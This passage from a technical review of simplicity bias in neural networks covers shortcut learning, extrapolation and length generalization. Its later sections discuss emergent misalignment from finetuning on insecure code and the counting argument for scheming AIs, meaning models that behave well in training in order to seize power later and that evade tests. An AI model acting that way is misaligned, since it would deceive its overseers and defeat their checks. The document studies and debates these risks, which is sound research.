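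Counterexamples in the training data can help more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model whose two inputs are a core feature of strength b that always matches the label and a shortcut of strength s that matches it with probability α. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient is proportional to

(b, s(2α − 1)),

so the shortcut gets the larger weight if s(2α − 1) > b. With b = 1, s = 2 and α = 0.95, the weights after one step are in the ratio 1 to 1.8, and the model misclassifies every counterexample.

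If training continues on the logistic loss, however, the maximum-margin theorem applies. Any weight on the shortcut moves some examples closer to the decision boundary, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar effect in neural networks. Once the network learns the examples that fit the shortcut, their gradients shrink and the counterexamples make up more of the total. In the linear example, counterexamples contribute 5 percent of the total gradient at the start. For a model that used only the shortcut, they would contribute half by the time the loss stopped falling.

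A large network can memorize the few training examples that contradict a shortcut and keep using the shortcut elsewhere. *When Data Imbalance Helps* cites work that traces such memorization to a small group of neurons, but itself finds that capable models can overcome the shortcut. Shah and colleagues' main datasets have no counterexamples, so nothing in the training data penalizes reliance on the simple feature.

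Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping early, adding normalization layers or training closer to the lazy regime, which would preserve more of the network's initial random features. They note that early stopping and lazy training may reduce accuracy on the original task. On the compression account, more varied training environments help by making the shortcut less predictive, and pretraining could help by reducing the bits needed to describe the robust rule. Limiting the dataset's size could help, but only if the robust rule is simpler than the alternative that replaces it.

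### Straight lines beyond the data

Training data may also say nothing at all about part of the input space. Predictions there depend entirely on the learner's bias.

As t increases, the input tv moves away from the origin along a fixed direction v. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit adds at most one kink to the output along this path, so the output is exactly linear in t beyond the last kink. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that in the kernel regime, the slope approaches its limit with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost linear just outside the range of the training data, and straight lines explained more than 99 percent of its variation.

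Such networks fail on most nonlinear functions outside the training range. For example, a network that learned x² between −1 and 1 and then continued along the tangent at x = 1 would predict 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. Xu and colleagues observed failures on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. But with suitable settings, networks extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is nonlinear but follows a straight line along each ray from the origin.

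Xu and colleagues proved that wide two-layer networks learn a linear function everywhere if they have enough data and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions badly when one input coordinate was constant in training or when some coordinates had only one sign. Linear regression only needs inputs that span the space, but a ReLU network can have different slopes in different directions, so it needs data from all of them. Spurious correlations leave such gaps in the training data, as when camels appear only in deserts and never on grass.

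Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones didn't, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend building the necessary nonlinearity into the architecture. In a shortest-path problem, for instance, the nonlinear step is taking a minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts need to learn only a linear function.

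### A bit that never changes

For functions of bits, the degree of the polynomial expansion can predict how a learner behaves on unseen inputs. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ is always +1 in training. Then x₁x₂ and x₂ are equal on every training example. A learner biased toward low degree learns x₂, which is wrong on every input with x₁ = −1.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) defines the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on terms of the highest degree. Ties are broken by the same sum at the next-highest degree, and so on. This function is unique for any set of training inputs.

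Majority is a less obvious example. The majority of three votes is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

If the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero. Adding any multiple of it changes nothing on the training data, and adding ½x₃ times it removes the product of all three bits. The result is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

For the unseen votes −1, −1, +1, this gives +1, although the majority is −1.

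Abbe and colleagues proved that random-feature models find the minimum-degree interpolator when the target depends on a fixed number of bits and the total number of bits d is large. These models have fixed random hidden units and train only the output weights, so they approximate the kernel regime. The hidden units contain terms of degree k with squared coefficients of about 1/dᵏ, so producing such a term requires output weights with a squared length at least of order dᵏ. With 100 bits, a product of two bits therefore requires a squared length around 100 times that required for a single bit. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weights that fit the data, so it favours low-degree terms.

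The proof holds only for some activation functions. Units that square their input give single bits no advantage over pairs, and ReLU units have only a weaker form of the bias. For linear networks, Abbe and colleagues proved a limited version of the result, for the case where one input stays fixed during training. When training starts from small weights, the network learns the constant part of the target with its output bias and hardly uses the fixed input.

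In experiments with 15 bits, transformers in which every token can attend to every other learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. In one test, the target was x₁x₂ and training never included inputs with both bits equal to −1. The transformers learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing inputs instead of +1. Fully connected networks and networks trained with very large learning rates had a weaker bias toward low degree and kept some of the higher-degree terms.

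### Longer inputs

Length generalization means solving longer problems than those in the training data. Abbe and colleagues study a version in which the number of bits is fixed but training includes only inputs with at most r bits equal to −1. Every function then has exactly one alternative of degree r or less that agrees with it on those inputs. For the parity of three bits and r = 1, the alternative is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2:

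| Number of bits equal to −1 | Parity | Degree-1 alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 |

For a parity of k bits, the squared test error of the minimum-degree interpolator is greater than C(k − 1, r)². With 15 bits and r = 10, this bound is more than a million, even though training covers about 94 percent of all inputs. When Abbe and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the 15-bit parity with smaller and smaller values of r, the coefficient of the full parity shrank and the low-degree coefficients grew.

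In another version, the extra positions hold a constant value on short inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator then ignores those positions. This is because replacing them with the constant preserves the fit and never raises the degree of a term. The learner therefore fails on any target that depends on the extra positions. Hahn and Rofin explain transformers' failure on long parities differently, by the sharpness of the solutions, and their explanation applies even if training finds the right rule for short inputs.

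A preference for short programs may allow better length generalization than a preference for low degree, because one short program can handle inputs of any length. Teney and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhou and others, in which transformers learned the shortest program that fitted the training data in RASP, a programming language modelled on the transformer's operations. But the shortest program that fits short inputs may not work on long ones. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two algorithms for the same task, only one of which works on longer inputs.

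### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that a bias towards short descriptions can itself cause failure outside the training distribution. Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and training covers all strings of up to four characters, of which only 01 and 0011 are positive. A list of these two strings can be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it rejects every longer string of the right form.

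Their main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and can read all the earlier ones as it writes the next. In a recursive model, each subproblem starts with a fresh context and returns only its answer. Yang and colleagues proved that this restriction barely changes how many examples a learner needs when the test data resemble the training data, because a transformer that reads everything can simulate the recursive model with only slightly more complexity.

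A rule that relies on the additional text can fail outside the training distribution. Suppose the learner finds a rule that uses the full text and is shorter than any rule that fits the data using only the current subproblem. This rule must answer at least one training subproblem wrongly when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the same rule applied to subproblems alone would fit the data and be just as short, contradicting the assumption.

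They tested this with six-layer transformers that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Training included worked solutions of up to 595 tokens:

| Length of test solution, relative to 595 tokens | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with isolated subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
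| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

This comparison doesn't show that the full-text models had learned a shortcut, because their inputs were longer than any in training, while most of the isolated subproblems were still of lengths seen in training.

Other experiments tested for shortcuts directly. In one, a number that appeared deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in training. When Yang and colleagues broke this link, models given the full text copied the number 92.7 percent of the time and were right 7.0 percent of the time. Models with isolated subproblems had no access to the number when they would have needed it for the shortcut, and they were right 87.3 percent of the time. Across six such shortcuts, models given the full text were nearly perfect on data like the training set, but their accuracy was between 0.3 and 14.7 percent when the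 link was broken.

The networks clearly used shortcuts when these were available, but the researchers had planted the shortcuts, and the experiments didn't measure the description length of what the networks learned. The networks may have learned to copy a number because it was easy to extract, as in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. Isolating subproblems works whatever the reason, but someone has to know which parts of the text are irrelevant.

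Longer training examples are another remedy. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves bounds in which, for a fixed total number of tokens, longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than more strings. A longer string can rule out a shortcut that fits every short one, such as the list containing only 01 and 0011.

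## Whether the theory can predict what large trained models do

Forecasting a large model's behaviour from a simplicity bias requires a specific measure of simplicity, an estimate made before training of how the possible behaviours score on it, and evidence that training at that scale favours low scores. Marty and colleagues came close when they predicted the dataset size at which a network would switch from one feature to another, but they did this only for small networks.

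Explaining a result afterwards is much easier than predicting it, because one can pick the measure of simplicity to suit the result. If a network learns a parity, one can cite the parity's short program, and if it fails, one can cite the parity's high sensitivity. A result can test a measure only if the measure was chosen beforehand.

### Forecasts about data and optimizers

One of the most practical attempts changes the training data of language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* starts from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that computes the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss and applies it to the original weights. The theory concerns linear self-attention, which learns one feature of its inputs at a time. Early on, the weight v for a feature of strength λ grows, in suitable units of time, as

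gradient descent: dv/dt = λ²v²

SAM: dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v,

where ρ is the distance to the nearby point. The researchers prove that SAM spreads learning time more evenly over the features, which they interpret as a weaker simplicity bias.

According to the equations, SAM has very little effect on how quickly features are learned relative to each other when training starts from small weights. If the weights start at 0.01 and the early phase ends when they reach about 1, a feature half as strong as another takes 4.008 times as long to learn under gradient descent, and SAM can only lower this ratio towards 4. In simulations, SAM learned features visibly more evenly and reached a lower test loss, but the theorem probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

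A variant of SAM took about six times the training time and twice the memory on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, so the researchers tried to even out learning by changing the training data instead. They briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model on 262,000 maths problems with solutions and recorded its loss on each example at five points during training. They then clustered the examples by their loss curves, which put about 38 percent in a hard group. Finally, they finetuned four models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on the full set plus extra copies of the hard examples. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains low-rank additions to them.

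All four models improved on maths benchmarks, with relative gains of up to 18 percent (a rise from 50 to 59 percent accuracy would be an 18 percent gain). The method helped with both Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam. Duplicating random examples made little difference, and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy, so longer training can't explain the gains.

The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The result is also weak evidence about simplicity, because "simple" here means whatever the small model learned quickly. The same prediction follows from the idea that a model should train on what it hasn't yet learned well.

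Weakening the simplicity bias may also do harm. Dragutinović and colleagues find that Muon trains faster because it avoids saddle points, but report that this may make it more prone to fitting spurious features. Whether a weaker bias helps depends on whether the model learns the useful features late, and the theory doesn't predict this.

If losing the bias is harmful, Muon's success in practice is puzzling. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) proposes that the noise in small batches restores the order of learning. Sign descent on a single weight illustrates this. Without noise, every step has the same size, however large the gradient. But if the noise is ten times as large as the gradient, the sign is often wrong, and the average step is about 8 percent of a full one. Doubling the gradient raises this to about 16 percent, so stronger features are again learned faster. The paper reports that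 smaller batches also led to lower effective rank in vision and language models. This comes closer to a real forecast, because effective rank is a specific measure and engineers know the batch size beforehand, but it concerns a model's internal representations rather than its behaviour.

### Finetuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and others found that finetuning language models to write insecure code also made them give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A team at the research organisation FAR.AI tested an explanation in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). They hypothesised that a pretrained model can already imitate a malicious character, and that LoRA has too little capacity to build a narrow new skill, so training strengthens the character instead. They predicted that misalignment would peak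 at intermediate ranks, because very low ranks would change the model too little and high ranks would allow it to learn the narrow skill.

They finetuned a 32-billion-parameter model three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Average misalignment did peak, at a rank of about 50. But only around 2 percent of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the explanation implies it should disappear.

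Two details of the method could have produced part of the decline at high ranks. The team stored the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192. They also excluded answers scored as incoherent. Answers in code tended to be scored that way, and the models that had learned the task best gave them more often. The forecast covered only the shape of the curve, because the hypothesis doesn't specify the rank at which misalignment should peak.

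The compression account of shortcuts makes a different forecast. Suppose a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (act maliciously) fit the finetuning data equally well. More insecure code then favors neither, so at any dataset size the model should learn the rule that takes fewer bits to add to the pretrained model. Adding ordinary conversations with harmless answers should count against the broad rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper by Soligo, Turner and others titled *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Forecasting which rule a new model will learn would require estimating how many bits each rule takes before finetuning the model. The account also has trouble explaining a misalignment rate of 2 percent, because the narrow rule implies a rate near zero and the broad one a much higher rate.

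### The counting argument for scheming

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith compares schemers with models that want what training rewards (such as collecting gold coins), models that want something closely correlated with it, and models that want the reward itself. The counting argument goes as follows:

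1. Models of all these kinds could earn high reward.
2. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do so.
3. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, provided that behaving well in training is a good way to pursue it.
4. Most of the possible models that earn high reward are therefore schemers.
5. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

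Carlsmith doubts the inference from the number of possible schemers to the probability that training produces one. The inference works if training is equally likely to pick any model that earns high reward, but training may favour some kinds over others. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, 100 gradient steps could make up for this if each halved the number of remaining candidates. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone gives a good reason to dismiss it.

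A related argument from simplicity holds that the simplest goal that earns high reward probably belongs to a schemer, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. If a trillion-parameter model spends at most 1 percent of its parameters on 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes at most about a million on average. But a capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand the world, so only the extra parameters needed to turn one into a goal matter. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's total. Schemers may also need extra parameters to work out when to behave well.

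Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because the model can use spare parameters to earn more reward, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if the probability of reaching a model halves with every extra bit, 50 bits make a schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith considers both kinds of selection but doesn't assume that probability follows simplicity so closely. The measured priors don't settle the question, because they come from small networks and describe input-output functions rather than goals.

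The simplicity argument leads to a distinctive prediction. If training strongly favoured the simplest goals regardless of the path it took, a schemer might want to maximize the amount of hydrogen in the universe, even if hydrogen had played no part in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals related to the training tasks.

### The overfitting objection and the replies

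In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning predicts overfitting, because a network must produce specific outputs on new inputs to generalize, but can produce any outputs there if it overfits. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, yet the network generalized.

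Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. They also deny that a model has a goal separate from its behaviour. They estimate the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and later commenters reply that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a model is a string of 1,000 bits. If memorizing the data fixes 600 bits and a general rule fixes 100, then 2⁴⁰⁰ strings encode memorization and 2⁹⁰⁰ encode the rule, so this count correctly predicts generalization.

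One commenter points out that this reply makes the counting argument equivalent to the simplicity argument. To conclude that schemers are likely, one has to show that scheming fixes fewer bits of the program than honest behaviour does. The commenter argues that it does, because random bits can fill in the goal in a schemer's program, while a helpful model's program has to specify helpfulness.

Another commenter asks what counting the possible rules adds if simplicity already explains which one a model learns, and cites an experiment by Langosco and others (2023). They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless stranger rules also fitted the new levels. The reply is that these agents were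 incapable of scheming, and that a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving it wouldn't rule out any of the schemer's possible goals.

Belrose and Pope argue that Carlsmith's looser argument would also have wrongly supported giving substantial weight to overfitting. This comparison is limited because researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new data, but a schemer would do well on any test it couldn't tell apart from training. Good test results are therefore much weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

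Others defend the argument by saying that not knowing the bias is itself a reason for concern. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) accepts that ignorance should make us uncertain, but not that it makes disaster probable. It compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is ⅓, ½ or ¼, depending on how the chord is chosen. A commenter objects that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of sampling goals, unless one builds them in. The author replies that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet natural selection made legs common.

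### What the measured biases bear on

The biases measured so far are mainly relevant to the final inference, which estimates how probable schemers are from how many there are. Experiments on frequency, degree and sensitivity show that training doesn't choose uniformly among the functions that fit the data. Work on staircases and parities also shows that a solution can have a short description and still be very hard for gradient descent to find, so an argument that compares only finished models omits a relevant factor.

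These experiments don't show how many goals would lead a capable model to scheme, or whether scheming would succeed. The answers depend on what the model knows about its training, how it reasons, and whether its goals persist through further training.

Belrose and Pope argue that the measured bias towards low frequencies counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Their argument depends on how frequency is measured. A change that occurs on very few inputs, as in the AND of 20 bits, hardly affects average sensitivity but can raise the degree a lot. It is also unclear how to apply either measure to a cue such as evidence that nobody is watching.

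### Deep learning as a search for short programs

If we should count programs, it matters which ones training tends to find. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for short programs, built from simple and reusable parts, that explain the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which halves a program's prior probability for every extra bit of length and then updates the probabilities on the data. No computer can do this exactly, but Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent does something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

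The main evidence comes from studies of trained networks' internals. One small transformer first memorized sums modulo 113 and only much later learned to solve new ones. By then it represented numbers as points on a circle and added their angles. In an image classifier, a unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts and fur. These cases show that networks can learn such programs, but not that training generally favors them. Furman acknowledges that results this clean are rare and that weight decay, an explicit penalty, drove the addition network's shift from memorizing sums to solving new ones.

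Commenters raised several objections, including parities as a counterexample. Furman accepts this counterexample and adds pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random although a short program computes them. Solomonoff induction would find these programs, but if SGD could learn them in a reasonable time, it could break standard cryptography. The hypothesis therefore has to be about short programs that training can reach in small steps.

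Another commenter notes that all networks with the same architecture have descriptions of the same length, so the bias must be towards simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replies that there is an intermediate level, the "effective program", which can be much simpler than the full set of weights, for example when many neurons are inactive. Two networks that compute the same function can have different effective programs and respond differently to further training. The commenter also points out that architecture and data augmentation affect generalization, which is hard to explain by a universal preference for short programs.

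Furman concedes that the effective program has no precise definition yet, and hopes that singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient, will supply one. Furman does draw one broad expectation from the hypothesis, that larger models have no reason in principle to hit a hard ceiling. But until someone can measure the length of an effective program, researchers can't use the hypothesis to predict whether a model finetuned on insecure code will learn the narrow rule or the broad one.
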